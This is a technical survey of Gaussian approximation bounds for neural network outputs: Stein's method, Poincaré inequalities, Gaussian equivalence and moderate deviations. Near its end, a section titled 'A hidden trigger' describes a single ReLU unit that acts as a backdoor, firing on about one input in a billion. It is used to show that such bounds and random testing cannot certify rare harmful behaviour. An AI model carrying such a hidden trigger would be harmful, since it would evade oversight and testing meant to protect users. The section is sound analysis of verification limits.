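Every unit shrinks by the same factor, so their sum does too. The quadratic network therefore satisfies the linearity condition exactly, with a = sin²(α), for any weights.

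We can also let the rotation angle go to zero. The difference W′ − W is then close to α times ∇W(x)·y, where ∇W is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Its third moment is of order α³, while a is of order α², so the second term of the bound disappears. Given x, the mean of (W′ − W)² is about α²|∇W(x)|², which leaves

Wasserstein distance ≤ √(2/π) · √Var(|∇W(x)|²/2).

The output is thus nearly Gaussian if the gradient has nearly the same length at all typical inputs. For orthogonal weight vectors and n = 1,000, |∇W|²/2 is |x|²/n, which varies by about 4.5% from input to input. The bound on the Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian is then 0.036, and the actual distance is about 0.014. If all weight vectors are equal, |∇W|²/2 is 1 + √2·W, so the gradient is zero where the output is lowest, and the output is far from Gaussian.

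For other networks, the rotation leaves a remainder. Any finite-variance function of a Gaussian vector is a sum of uncorrelated polynomials, called Hermite components, one for each degree. The rotation multiplies the degree-q component by cos^q(α), so components of different degrees shrink by different factors. The quadratic network has only a degree-2 component. For a ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian pre-activation, degree 1 accounts for 73% of the variance, degree 2 for 23%, and higher degrees for 3%.

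Chatterjee and Meckes explain in *Multivariate normal approximation using exchangeable pairs* that the method tolerates a remainder if it is negligible compared to a. The condition involves only the average given W, and averaging over all inputs with the same output may cancel most of the remainder. Proving this would require knowing how the parts vary together, which is about as hard as the original problem.

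### Several quantities at once

A multivariate version can deal with parts that shrink at different speeds. *Multivariate normal approximation with Stein's method of exchangeable pairs* (2009), by Reinert and Röllin, replaces the number a by a matrix Λ, so that a random vector V must satisfy

E[V′ − V | V] = −ΛV.

For the quadratic network with one redrawn coordinate, let V have two entries, the part of the output with squares and the part with products. The condition then holds exactly for a diagonal Λ with entries 1/d and 2/d. The output is the sum of the entries of V, so it is nearly Gaussian if V is nearly jointly Gaussian.

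Ross, in *An introduction to Stein's method*, works through a similar case in which V has two components, the number of heads and the number of pairs of neighboring heads in a sequence of biased coin flips, both centered and scaled. When one flip is redrawn, the expected change in the number of pairs depends on the number of heads as well as the number of pairs, so Λ has a nonzero off-diagonal entry. The resulting bound applies to test functions with three bounded derivatives. Converting it to a bound on the error in probabilities of convex sets requires taking a fourth root, so an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.1 even before constants are included.

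The earlier theorem of Chatterjee and Meckes requires every entry of V to shrink at the same rate. It covers a quadratic network with several outputs, because the rotation shrinks all of them by cos²(α). The error then depends on how much the inner products between the gradients of different outputs vary from input to input. Meckes (2009), in *On Stein's method for multivariate normal approximation*, combines the matrix condition with the sharper estimates from the work with Chatterjee to get better rates. These results do not settle the ReLU case, because ReLU has components of infinitely many degrees and no finite V contains them all.

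### Resampling without the linearity condition

Chatterjee (2008), in *A new method of normal approximation*, removes the linearity condition. The inputs x₁, …, x_d must be independent but can have any distribution. Take an independent copy of the input, and replace the coordinates of x by those of the copy one at a time, in random order, until nothing of x remains. Let A be the set of coordinates replaced before coordinate j, and let xᴬ be the input at that point. Write Δⱼg(x) for the change in the output g when we replace coordinate j in the original input, and Δⱼg(xᴬ) for the change when we replace it in xᴬ. Then define

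T = ½ · Σⱼ (average over orders of Δⱼg(x) · Δⱼg(xᴬ)).

An exact identity expresses the covariance of any two functions of x through products of this kind. Applied to a standardized output W and to f(W), it gives E[W f(W)] ≈ E[f′(W) T], because replacing one coordinate changes f(W) by about f′(W) times the change in W. If T is nearly constant, W is nearly Gaussian. In terms of the variance σ² of g, which is also the mean of T, the theorem states that

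Wasserstein distance ≤ √Var(E[T | g]) / σ² + Σⱼ E|Δⱼg(x)|³ / (2σ³),

where the distance is for the output after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1.

No derivatives appear, so the inputs can be discrete. Chatterjee works out the bound for quadratic functions of independent ±1 inputs, which include the quadratic network. With 1,000 random weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it comes to about 0.36, while the true distance is about 0.014. (The printed constant in the second term is 5/2, which would give 0.30, but the moment inequality that the proof cites needs about 3.2.)

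With 1,000 orthogonal weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the sum of the zᵢ² is |x|², which equals 1,000 for every ±1 input, so the output never varies. With Gaussian inputs, the same weights gave the smallest skewness in the earlier table. The theorem does not rule out a constant output because it takes σ² as given, and Chatterjee treats a lower bound on the variance as a separate problem.

Chatterjee also has a version for functions in which few inputs interact. Two coordinates do not interact if the effect of replacing one is the same whether or not we replace the other. For a differentiable function, this means their mixed second derivative is zero. The interaction graph may change with the input, and it connects inputs, whereas the dependency graphs of the previous section connect units. In a dense nonlinear network, nearly all pairs of inputs interact, and the bound grows with the width.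 The strength of the interactions matters in that case, and *Empirical bounds for functions with weak interactions* (2018) applies Chatterjee's general theorem to functions whose interactions are weak.

### The second-order Poincaré inequality

For Gaussian inputs, derivatives can replace the discrete changes. The earlier Poincaré inequality holds for a standard Gaussian vector with constant 1, so the gradient of the output g limits its variance:

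Var(g(x)) ≤ E|∇g(x)|².

*Fluctuations of eigenvalues and second order Poincaré inequalities* (Chatterjee, 2007) shows how to use second derivatives in a similar way to prove that g is nearly Gaussian. The proof has three steps.

The first step is a formula for T. Let W be the standardized output, let y be fresh noise, and set

T(x) = ∫ (1/(2√t)) ∇W(x) · E[∇W(√t x + √(1 − t) y)] dt,

with t running from 0 to 1 and the expectation over y. This compares the gradient at x with the gradients at inputs that share less and less with x. Gaussian integration by parts then shows that

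E[W f(W)] = E[f′(W) T(x)]

exactly, with no linearity condition and no remainder. Taking f(w) = w shows that T has mean 1. For the quadratic network, T is |∇W|²/2, the same quantity that came out of the rotation.

Stein's method now gives a total variation distance of at most 2√Var(T). To bound this variance, Chatterjee applies the Poincaré inequality once more, to T itself. Since T is built from gradients, its own gradient contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of g. Let ‖H‖ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of H, which is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. The result is

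total variation distance ≤ 2√5 · (E|∇g|⁴)^(1/4) · (E‖H‖⁴)^(1/4) / σ².

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, and its Hessian is zero. For other functions, if we ignore the averages, the bound is the product of ‖H‖/|∇g| and |∇g|²/σ². By the Poincaré inequality, the mean of |∇g|² is at least σ², so moving one unit along the gradient typically changes the output by at least about one standard deviation. The other factor, ‖H‖/|∇g|, is the relative change in the gradient over the same distance. The output is therefore nearly Gaussian if the function is nearly linear on the scale of its fluctuations.

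The function need not be nearly linear on any larger scale. For the quadratic network with 1,000 orthogonal weight vectors, moving one unit along the gradient changes the output by about 1.4 standard deviations and the gradient by only 3% of its length. But two typical inputs are about 45 units apart, and their gradients are nearly perpendicular. The output is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. Chatterjee remarks that a small Hessian does not seem to give the function any special structure, such as being close to a sum of functions of single coordinates, and calls the cause of the Gaussian behavior "quite mysterious".

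### The bounds at width 1,000

For the quadratic network, all the quantities in the inequality follow from the matrix S of inner products between weight vectors. If λ is its largest eigenvalue, the bound equals

4√5 · λ/√tr(S²) · (1 + 2tr(S⁴)/tr(S²)²)^(1/4),

while 2√Var(T) is √8 · √tr(S⁴)/tr(S²). For the five sets of weight vectors in the earlier skewness table, with n = 1,000, this gives:

| Weight vectors | Actual total variation distance | 2√Var(T) | Second-order Poincaré bound |
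|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.28 |
| Random directions, d = 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Random directions, d = 10 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 3.4 |
| Every pair with inner product 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 11 |
| All equal | 0.45 | 2.8 | 12 |

Bounds above 1 again give no information. In the first two rows, the bound has the correct rate, 1/√n, but is 25 and 40 times too large, respectively. For random directions with as many inputs as units, the bound falls below 0.1 at a width of about 64,000.

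In the last two rows, a better constant would not help, because the output does not become Gaussian at any width. Chatterjee notes that a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs is nearly Gaussian exactly when the square of its largest eigenvalue is small compared to the sum of the squares of all its eigenvalues. That ratio is 0.001 for orthogonal vectors, 0.008 for random ones with d = 1,000, and 0.93 when every inner product is 0.1. For d = 10, the ratio is about 0.13 and the output is within 0.12 of a Gaussian, but the second-order bound does not show this.

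For the orthogonal network, the true distance is 0.011, and each step of the proof loosens the bound. Stein's method replaces an average of f′(W)(1 − T), in which positive and negative values partly cancel, with a bound on its absolute value, which raises the figure to 0.089. Applying the Poincaré inequality to T raises it to 0.13. The remaining increase comes from separating the gradient from the Hessian with inequalities that hold for every smooth function.

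### Later refinements

Nourdin, Peccati and Reinert (2008), in *Second order Poincaré inequalities and CLTs on Wiener space*, extended the inequality to functions of infinitely many Gaussian variables. Their proof also lowers the constant from 2√5 to √10. In the example, this reduces 0.28 to 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.57, and the other three rows stay above 1. They also bound the Wasserstein distance, and for a standardized output that bound is half as large.

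*An Improved Second Order Poincaré Inequality for Functionals of Gaussian Fields* (Vidotto, 2017) addresses a different weakness. The mean of ‖H‖⁴ is usually impossible to compute, and bounding it can worsen the rate. For example, if the weight vectors are orthogonal and φ is a cubic polynomial, the Hessian is diagonal in suitable coordinates, with entries proportional to the pre-activations. The largest of 1,000 entries, which determines ‖H‖, is more than three times the size of a typical one, and this factor keeps growing with the width. Vidotto's bound uses only second moments of the entries of H² and of products of partial derivatives, which one can often compute directly.

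There is no such gain for the quadratic network, where H is constant. Vidotto's theorem gives 0.33 for orthogonal weight vectors. (The theorem has the constant 4, but the introduction states the inequality with 2√3, which would give 0.29.) For random directions with d = 1,000, the bound depends on the coordinates because it sums absolute values of matrix entries. It is about 1.6 in the original coordinates and about 0.62 after rotating the inputs to the eigenvectors of H. A general network has a different Hessian at every input, so no single rotation would work for all of them.

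### Use on trained networks

These inequalities don't require random weights, so they apply to a trained network as long as the new inputs are independent of the training. In practice, people have used them mostly for networks with random weights and a fixed input. Vidotto and Zheng (2026), in *Functional second-order Gaussian Poincaré inequalities*, describe an earlier application to Gaussian networks as having "a fixed input".

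Chatterjee allows inputs that are Gaussian, or independent inputs that are smooth functions of Gaussians with bounded first and second derivatives. This covers pixels with uniformly distributed brightness but not words or other discrete symbols. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the bound is multiplied by ‖Σ‖^(3/2), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. If every two pixels of a 224-by-224 image have a correlation of 0.01, this factor is about 11,000. A larger σ² can offset part of this increase, but only if the network responds to overall brightness.

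We also need bounds on the derivatives. For one hidden layer, suppose that |φ′| ≤ s₁ and |φ″| ≤ s₂. The inequality with the constant √10 then implies

total variation distance ≤ √10 · s₁s₂ · |a| · max|aᵢ| · λ^(3/2) / σ²,

where a is the vector of output weights and λ is again the largest eigenvalue of S. Everything here except σ² comes directly from the weights. For tanh units with output weights ±1/√n, random signs and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.20 if the weight vectors are orthogonal. If they have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 1.5 and gives no information. Part of the loss comes from the gradient, which the formula allows to be as long as 2 when its typical length is about 0.7.

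For networks with more layers, the usual method bounds the derivatives by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, so the overestimate compounds with each layer. At initialization with ω = 2, each square weight matrix of a wide ReLU network can stretch some vector by a factor of 2.8, but the gradient typically keeps about the same length from layer to layer. After ten layers, the product of the norms is about 33,000 times too large.

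ReLU raises a further difficulty because it has no second derivative at zero. Everywhere else its second derivative is zero, so ignoring the kinks would give a bound of zero for every ReLU network, which is false. Rounding off each kink over a short interval makes φ″ large there, and in a wide layer at least one unit's input will nearly always fall in that interval.

It is better to stop at the bound 2√Var(T), which needs only first derivatives. For one hidden layer of ReLU units with weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, the integral in T has a closed form:

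T(x) = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) · 1[zᵢ > 0] · K(zⱼ).

Here 1[zᵢ > 0] is 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise. K(z) equals 1 − exp(z²/2)Φ(−z) for z ≥ 0 and exp(z²/2)Φ(z) for z < 0, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most t. With 1,000 orthogonal weight vectors and equal output weights, the bound is 0.064, and the true total variation distance is about 0.0065.

For trained weights, one would have to estimate Var(T) by evaluating this formula at many random inputs. The same applies to the fourth moments in the second-order inequality. The resulting bound then holds only with some statistical confidence, and the estimates can be far too low if the sample misses rare inputs with very large gradients.

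Once we sample, we can also compare the outputs with a Gaussian directly. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an empirical distribution, we can estimate the probability of exceeding any threshold to within 0.014, with 95% confidence, from 10,000 independent outputs. This holds for every network and input distribution, and it is more precise than the value of 0.064 for the orthogonal ReLU network. A sampled derivative bound helps only with total variation distance, which covers arbitrary events and which the empirical distribution alone cannot bound.

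## Gaussian bounds for networks with given weights

The derivative bounds apply to any smooth function of Gaussian inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, other theorems directly use the inner products between the units' weight vectors. They come from research on learning and concern Gaussian equivalence, the property that a few weighted sums of a layer's non-linear values behave like Gaussians with the same means and covariances.

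The term "Gaussian equivalence" does not always refer to random inputs. In *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, Bassetti and De Palma (2026) fix a bounded set of inputs and draw the weights of a convolutional network independently. They prove that the outputs converge to a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows, but their theorem gives no error rate.

### A bound from the weight vectors

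Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, take the weights as given. Let x be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let the n hidden units have values φ(wᵢ·x) with fixed weight vectors wᵢ. (In the paper this layer generates artificial data for another network to learn from, but the mathematics is the same.) Their Theorem 2 covers K weighted sums of the hidden values together with M linear functions of the input,

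yₖ = n^(−1/2) · Σ bₖᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) and ℓₘ = d^(−1/2) · Σ vₘᵣ xᵣ,

where K and M stay fixed as n and d grow in proportion. It makes three assumptions:

- A1: every wᵢ has length 1.
- A2: φ is three times differentiable, and E[φ(Z)⁴], E[φ′(Z)²] and E[φ″(Z)²] are bounded for a standard Gaussian Z.
- A3: the weights bₖᵢ are bounded.

A Lipschitz φ such as ReLU also qualifies, but with a slower rate.

The bound depends on how much of φ is linear, quadratic and cubic, measured by c₁ = E[φ(Z)Z], c₂ = E[φ(Z)(Z² − 1)]/√2 and c₃ = E[φ(Z)(Z³ − 3Z)]/√6. As before, S is the matrix of inner products wᵢ·wⱼ. Let R be S with its diagonal set to zero, and let ∘ mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry. Then define

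M₁ = n^(−1/2) · (c₁² R² + c₂² (R²)∘S),

M₂ = c₂² (R∘R)² + c₃² ((R∘R)²)∘S.

Write B, V and H for the matrices whose rows are the output weights, the coefficients of the linear functions and the weight vectors wᵢ. The distance between the joint distribution of all the yₖ and ℓₘ and a Gaussian with the same means and covariances is at most a constant times

‖B M₁^(1/2)‖²/n + ‖B M₂^(1/2)‖/√n + ‖V Hᵀ‖²/(d√n) + (1 + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)⁴)/√n.

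The sum is over all pairs with i ≠ j, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. (The proof ends with a further term, c₁²‖BH‖²/n^(3/2), which the theorem leaves out. It is of order 1/√n when the outputs have bounded variance.)

The distance uses smooth test functions whose second and third derivatives are at most 1. For a network with several outputs, it is the largest such distance over all linear combinations of the outputs whose coefficient vector has length at most 1. Converting the bound to Kolmogorov distance again requires taking a fourth root, so a rate of 1/√n becomes n^(−1/8). The paper also doesn't compute the constant, so the theorem doesn't provide a numerical bound for a particular network.

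Unlike the theorems about most directions, this one has a condition that we can check for the weights at hand, including trained ones.

### What makes the bound small

The proof uses Lindeberg's method to replace the hidden units one at a time by Gaussian variables c₁zᵢ + noise, where zᵢ = wᵢ·x and the noise is independent of everything else. (We can assume that φ has mean zero.) The difficulty is that the rest of the output also depends on zᵢ, because every other pre-activation can be written as

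zⱼ = (wᵢ·wⱼ) zᵢ + a part independent of zᵢ.

The replacement has the same correlation with zᵢ as the original unit, so the linear part of this dependence cancels. The remaining part depends on the squared slope and the curvature of the rest of the output as a function of zᵢ. For one output, the average slope is c₁Σbⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)/√n, and the average curvature is proportional to c₂Σbⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²/√n. The squared slopes enter M₁, and the squared curvatures enter M₂.

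Positive and negative inner products can cancel in the slope, but the curvature depends on their squares, which are never negative, so only the signs of the output weights can make its terms cancel. The curvature is also zero on average if c₂ = 0, which holds for every odd φ.

If the weight vectors are orthogonal, R, M₁ and M₂ are all zero, and for a single output the bound is of order 1/√n, as in the Berry-Esseen theorem. Goldt and colleagues also work out two cases where R is nonzero. In one, the weights are random and independent. In the other, every pair of weight vectors has the same inner product c/√n for some constant c, so they all have a component in a shared direction. In both cases the bound is still of order 1/√n if the output weights are orthogonal to the vector with all entries equal.

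We can see the difference in the earlier quadratic network, with φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and n = 1,000. The table shows the terms of the bound without the unknown constant. The output weights bᵢ are either all 1, or 1 for half of the units and −1 for the rest.

| Weight vectors | Output weights | M₁ term | M₂ term | Last term | Skewness over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
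| Random directions, d = 1,000 | equal | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Random directions, d = 1,000 | mixed signs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Every inner product 1/√n | equal | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.12 |
| Every inner product 1/√n | mixed signs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

An inner product of 1/√n is about 0.03 here, which is typical for two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. When the inner products all have the same sign and the output weights are equal, the skewness is 1.12 and approaches 1 rather than 0 as the width grows, but mixed signs remove the skewness.

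The second row shows a weakness of the theorem. The output becomes Gaussian as the width grows, but the M₂ term stays at 1. The units share the fluctuations in the length of x, which are nearly Gaussian in high dimensions, but this cannot be used in the proof. A large bound is therefore not evidence that the output is far from Gaussian.

The last term limits the inner products even if the output weights have mixed signs. If all inner products are equal, they must be smaller than order n^(−3/8) for it to be small, or about 0.075 at width 1,000. (The paper's appendix gives the looser limit n^(−1/4), but that only ensures that the eigenvalues of M₁ and M₂ other than the largest are small.) Since the term sums fourth powers over all pairs, it allows a few units to be strongly correlated. It stays small with a group of identical units if the group has far fewer than n^(1/4) members.

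### Weakly correlated features and trained output weights

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, prove a similar central limit theorem using Stein's method. They need it to study a network with random hidden weights, where only the output weights are trained.

The central limit theorem itself takes both sets of weights as given. It requires an odd φ with three bounded derivatives, and weight vectors with

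|wᵢ·wⱼ| ≤ κ/√n for i ≠ j, and | |wᵢ|² − 1 | ≤ κ/√n,

where κ grows more slowly than n^(1/8). The labels depend on one further direction, which must satisfy the same conditions. The norm ‖H‖ can grow no faster than a power of log n. For differentiable test functions that grow no faster than |y|^q, with q at least 1, the error is then at most a power of log n divided by √n, times

[1 + max|bᵢ| · (1 + κ⁴)] · [1 + (|b|/√n)^(2q+1)] / μ².

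Here μ² is the part of the variance of φ(Z) that its linear part does not explain. The largest output weight appears in the result because a single dominant unit could make the output non-Gaussian. The factor 1/μ² comes from the method, since the output is nearly Gaussian when φ is nearly linear. For test functions with jumps, Hu and Lu get a rate of about n^(−1/8).

These conditions are stricter than those of Goldt and colleagues in two ways. First, the limit on inner products applies to every pair, so in a wide layer a single pair of strongly correlated units violates it. Second, a shared direction violates the condition on ‖H‖ regardless of the signs of the output weights, because ‖H‖ is of order n^(1/4) when every inner product is c/√n.

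Applying the theorem to trained output weights takes more work, because they depend on the training inputs. Hu and Lu start from a network trained on the true hidden values and replace these values with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time. At each step they consider the output weights b′ that training would give without the current example. Since b′ is independent of that example, the central limit theorem applies to the network's output on it with weights b′. A quadratic approximation then shows that the change in the minimized training objective from adding the example depends almost entirely on this output. Each replacement changes the objective per unit by about n^(−3/2), up to logarithms, and the number of examples is of order n, so the total change is about 1/√n.

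The argument would fail with the fully trained weights. Hu and Lu demonstrate this with a tanh network of width 900 on 600-dimensional inputs, trained with logistic loss on 1,800 examples. Its outputs on those examples are visibly non-Gaussian, and they move further from Gaussian as the penalty on large weights shrinks. The central limit theorem concerns the outputs on new inputs.

The hidden weights must also belong to what Hu and Lu call the admissible set, which has three conditions:

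- All inner products are at most (log n)²/√n, and all squared lengths are within that distance of 1.
- ‖H‖ is at most 1 + 2√(n/d).
- The largest trained output weight is, on average over training sets, at most a power of log n at every step of the exchange.

Gaussian random weights satisfy all three conditions with probability close to 1 when n is large. One can check the inner products and ‖H‖ directly for given weights, but the condition on inner products rules out little at realistic sizes. At width 1,000 the limit is 1.5, which every pair of unit vectors satisfies because their inner product is at most 1. The limit falls below 0.1 only at a width of about 6 million.

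From these steps Hu and Lu prove that the training and test errors approach those of a linear model with Gaussian noise. They assume random hidden weights, a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty on the output weights. They expect most of the proof to work for deterministic hidden weights too, but say one technical difficulty remains. They also expect the result to hold for activation functions that are not odd. In their simulations with ReLU, the errors already closely match those of the linear model with 200-dimensional inputs and 600 examples.

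### The conjecture for deep networks

The theorems above cover one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs. Goldt and colleagues consider deeper networks. In their setup, a generator of any depth turns a Gaussian vector c into data x, such as an image. A teacher network with random weights computes the label from c, and a student network learns to predict it from x. They conjecture that the pre-activations of the teacher and the trained student become jointly Gaussian over new inputs as the dimensions grow. Each student pre-activation is a weighted sum of the generator's outputs, so the conjecture concerns a deep network with fixed weights.

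The conjecture requires the generated data to satisfy "some weak correlation property", which the paper does not specify. Goldt and colleagues describe Theorem 2 as a proof of the conjecture for one-layer generators. Even for these, one has to check that training does not align the student's weights with the leading eigenvectors of M₁ and M₂.

They test the conjecture by using it to predict how well the student learns. If the pre-activations are Gaussian, the test error depends only on their variances and covariances, and equations describe how these change during training. The generator enters the equations only through the covariances of x with itself and with c, which one can estimate by sampling. The students in these runs have two hidden units and see each example only once. Goldt and colleagues compare the predictions with a single training run for each of several generators:

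| Generator | Weights | Dimension of c | Dimension of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | random | 800 | 8,000 |
| Five-layer convolutional (dcGAN) | random | 100 | 3,072 |
| Invertible network (realNVP) | trained on CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 3,072 |

The realNVP generator has about 6.3 million trained parameters. In a separate test, they fit a logistic regression on random features of images from a dcGAN trained on grayscale CIFAR-100. They compare the regression's test error with the prediction for different numbers of examples. They report good or very good agreement in all cases.

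These experiments are the best evidence in the paper for deep trained weights, but they measure test errors and covariances, not the distance of the pre-activations from a Gaussian. In the experiments with two-unit students, the predicted test error could be accurate even if the pre-activations were noticeably skewed. Both teacher and student use the error function as φ, which is odd, so every average in the equations is of an even function of the pre-activations, and a small skewness does not change such averages to first order.

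### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also studies random hidden weights and trained output weights, but with the numbers of units and examples growing like d² instead of d. Theorem 2 gives no useful bound in this case. For n random directions, the sum of the fourth powers of the inner products is about 3n²/d², which is now of order n, so the last term of the bound grows like √n.

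In this regime training can learn a quadratic function of the input. Wen and colleagues explain the consequence with a model that is simple enough to solve, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on all quadratic polynomials. Its output is

f(x) = (xᵀAx − tr(A))/√2

for a symmetric matrix A, and training gives A = αA* + E. Here A* is the matrix of the true function, and the largest eigenvalue of E in absolute value goes to zero. By the eigenvalue criterion for quadratic functions from the previous section, the contribution of E is nearly Gaussian. The contribution of A* depends on the target. If the target is a random polynomial, A* has no large eigenvalue either and the whole output is nearly Gaussian. If the target depends on a single direction u, then A* = uuᵀ, and the output is approximately

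α(G₁² − 1)/√2 + τG₂,

where G₁ = u·x, G₂ is an independent standard Gaussian and τ² is the sum of the squared entries of E. This does not become Gaussian as d grows. When α = τ, the skewness is 1, and the output is more than four standard deviations above its mean for about 0.37% of inputs, compared with 0.0032% for a Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues show the same effect in simulations with 50-dimensional inputs. They compare a target that depends on one direction of the input with a random polynomial for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions. The predicted test error is correct in every case for the random polynomial, but for the one-direction target it is correct only if both training and testing use squared error. It is wrong if training uses hinge loss, which is common in classification, or if the test counts misclassified inputs. Squared error depends only on means and covariances,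 so predicting it correctly does not show that the output is Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues solve this with a conditional Gaussian model. It keeps the projection of the input onto the few directions that matter for the target, along with the non-Gaussian quadratic features that depend on this projection, and makes everything else Gaussian. They prove that the model gives the correct limits of the training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses. In the example, the only non-Gaussian part is (G₁² − 1)/√2. To use this model for a given network, we would have to know which directions to keep. The proof also assumes random hidden weights.

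Training the hidden weights can break Gaussian equivalence even when width and input dimension grow in proportion. In 2022, Jimmy Ba, Murat Erdogdu and co-authors studied the first gradient step on the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer. The step adds approximately a multiple of one shared direction to every weight vector. They proved that for small learning rates, Gaussian equivalence still holds and retraining the output weights cannot beat the best linear function of the input. With a sufficiently large learning rate, retraining can beat that linear function for certain targets. Gaussian equivalence must then fail, because the equivalent features are linear functions of the input plus noise.

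In the quadratic network, a small change to the weights can make the output far from Gaussian. Suppose the 1,000 weight vectors are orthonormal, and a training step adds u/3 or −u/3 to each, where u is a unit vector orthogonal to all of them. After we rescale the vectors to length 1, the inner product of any two is 0.1 or −0.1. The signs make no difference because φ is even, so with equal output weights the step raises the skewness from 0.09 to 2.52, the same value as when every inner product was 0.1. Conditional on u·x, the output is nearly Gaussian, but its mean depends on (u·x)².

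### Guaranteed errors through several layers

For a deep network, one could approximate the distribution of each layer's values in turn and add up the errors. Suppose that the approximation for one layer is within Wasserstein distance e of the truth. If the slope of φ is at most 1, the next layer multiplies this distance by at most s, the norm of its weight matrix. Approximating the new layer's distribution adds an error δ, so the next distance is at most

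s·e + δ.

This guarantee holds for any weights, but the norms multiply from layer to layer, so it has the same weakness as the derivative bounds for deep networks.

If the approximation is Gaussian, δ is also large from the start. A ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian pre-activation is zero half of the time, and its Wasserstein-2 distance to the closest Gaussian is 0.30, about half of its standard deviation. Squared distances add over units, so a layer of 1,000 such units is at least 0.30 · √1,000, or 9.5, from every Gaussian. If the weight vectors are orthogonal and the output weights all equal 1/√1,000, the output is close to Gaussian by the Berry-Esseen theorem. But a bound that first approximates the whole layer by a Gaussian is at least 9.5, while the output's standard deviation is only 0.58.

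This is also why we cannot prove the deep conjecture by applying Theorem 2 to one layer after another. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and shows only that a few weighted sums of the hidden values are nearly Gaussian, but the next layer receives all of them. A proof would have to track the sums that affect the final output, which depend on the later weights.

Other methods bound probabilities without a Gaussian approximation. In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to compute an upper limit on the probability that a given network's output violates a safety requirement. Their method uses only the mean and covariance of the inputs, so the limit must hold for every input distribution with that mean and covariance, which makes it loose for rare events. Even for a linear network, the limit on the probability that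 an output is at least four standard deviations above its mean cannot be lower than 1/17, or 5.9%.

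## Why a small distance from Gaussian does not bound rare events

The Gaussian approximation bounds given so far limit absolute error. Suppose a network's output is within total variation distance e of a Gaussian, and an event has probability p under that Gaussian. The true probability then lies between p − e and p + e. Kolmogorov distance gives the same guarantee for the event that the output exceeds a threshold. If e is 0.01, the guarantee is useful when p is 0.3. But when p is one in a million, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.010001, which is about 10,000 times the Gaussian value.

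### The number of terms an absolute bound needs

For a sum of n independent terms with variance 1 and third absolute moment close to 1, the Berry-Esseen theorem with Shevtsova's constant limits the error of the Gaussian approximation to about 0.469/√n. Bringing this bound down to one in a million takes 2.2 × 10¹¹ terms, and the error could still be as large as the probability of a one-in-a-million event. Using the bound to guarantee that probability to within 10% takes 2.2 × 10¹³ terms.

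A better proof would not help much. For fair coin flips the true Kolmogorov distance is about 0.4/√n, so reducing it to one in a million still requires 1.6 × 10¹¹ flips. The error is this large only near the middle of the distribution and is far smaller in the tail. Kolmogorov distance is the largest error over all thresholds, so a bound on it cannot show that the tail error is smaller.

If the error were exactly 1/n, a million terms would be enough to reduce it to one in a million. The theorems for random Gaussian weights give bounds that shrink at this rate, but the constants can be large. For the quadratic network with Gaussian output weights, the bound was 0.11 at width 1,000, so it reaches one in a million only at a width of about 110 million.

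### A hidden trigger

Take a harmless network whose inputs are standard Gaussian and whose output has variance 1. Add one ReLU unit that contributes

630 · max(0, u·x − 6)

to the output, where u is a fixed unit vector. Since u·x is a standard Gaussian, it exceeds 6 on about one input in a billion. On those inputs the new unit adds 100 to the output on average, and on all others the two networks are identical.

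The probability of any event differs between the two networks by at most the probability of the trigger, so the total variation distance between their outputs is at most 10⁻⁹. By the triangle inequality, their distances from any Gaussian also differ by at most 10⁻⁹. A bound of 0.01 for the harmless network therefore implies a bound of 0.01 + 10⁻⁹ for the dangerous one. The network would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ independent terms for the Berry-Esseen bound to be as small as the trigger probability.

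The same limit applies if outputs are graded for harm instead of counted as failures. Chen notes that total variation distance bounds the difference in the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so the trigger changes the average harm score on that scale by at most 10⁻⁹. Wasserstein-1 distance depends on the size of the outputs, but the trigger changes it by only about 10⁻⁷. Random testing would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

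The trigger could still matter in practice, because it would fire on half of the inputs if they changed so that u·x had mean 6. Any theorem that bounds rare events must therefore include a condition that the harmless network meets but the dangerous one does not.

### Bounding the ratio of the tails

Moderate-deviation theorems compare the true tail with the Gaussian tail by their ratio. Harald Cramér proved the first results of this kind in 1938. Let W be the sum of n independent, identically distributed terms with mean 0 and variance 1, divided by √n. Suppose that E[exp(t|X₁|)] is finite for some t > 0, which limits how heavy the tails of each term can be. Then

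P(W > x)/(1 − Φ(x)) = 1 + O((1 + x³)/√n) for 0 ≤ x ≤ a·n^(1/6),

where a and the constant in the error term depend on t and on the size of that expectation. Chen, Fang and Shao (2009), in *From Stein identities to moderate deviations*, note that both the range and the order of the error are optimal.

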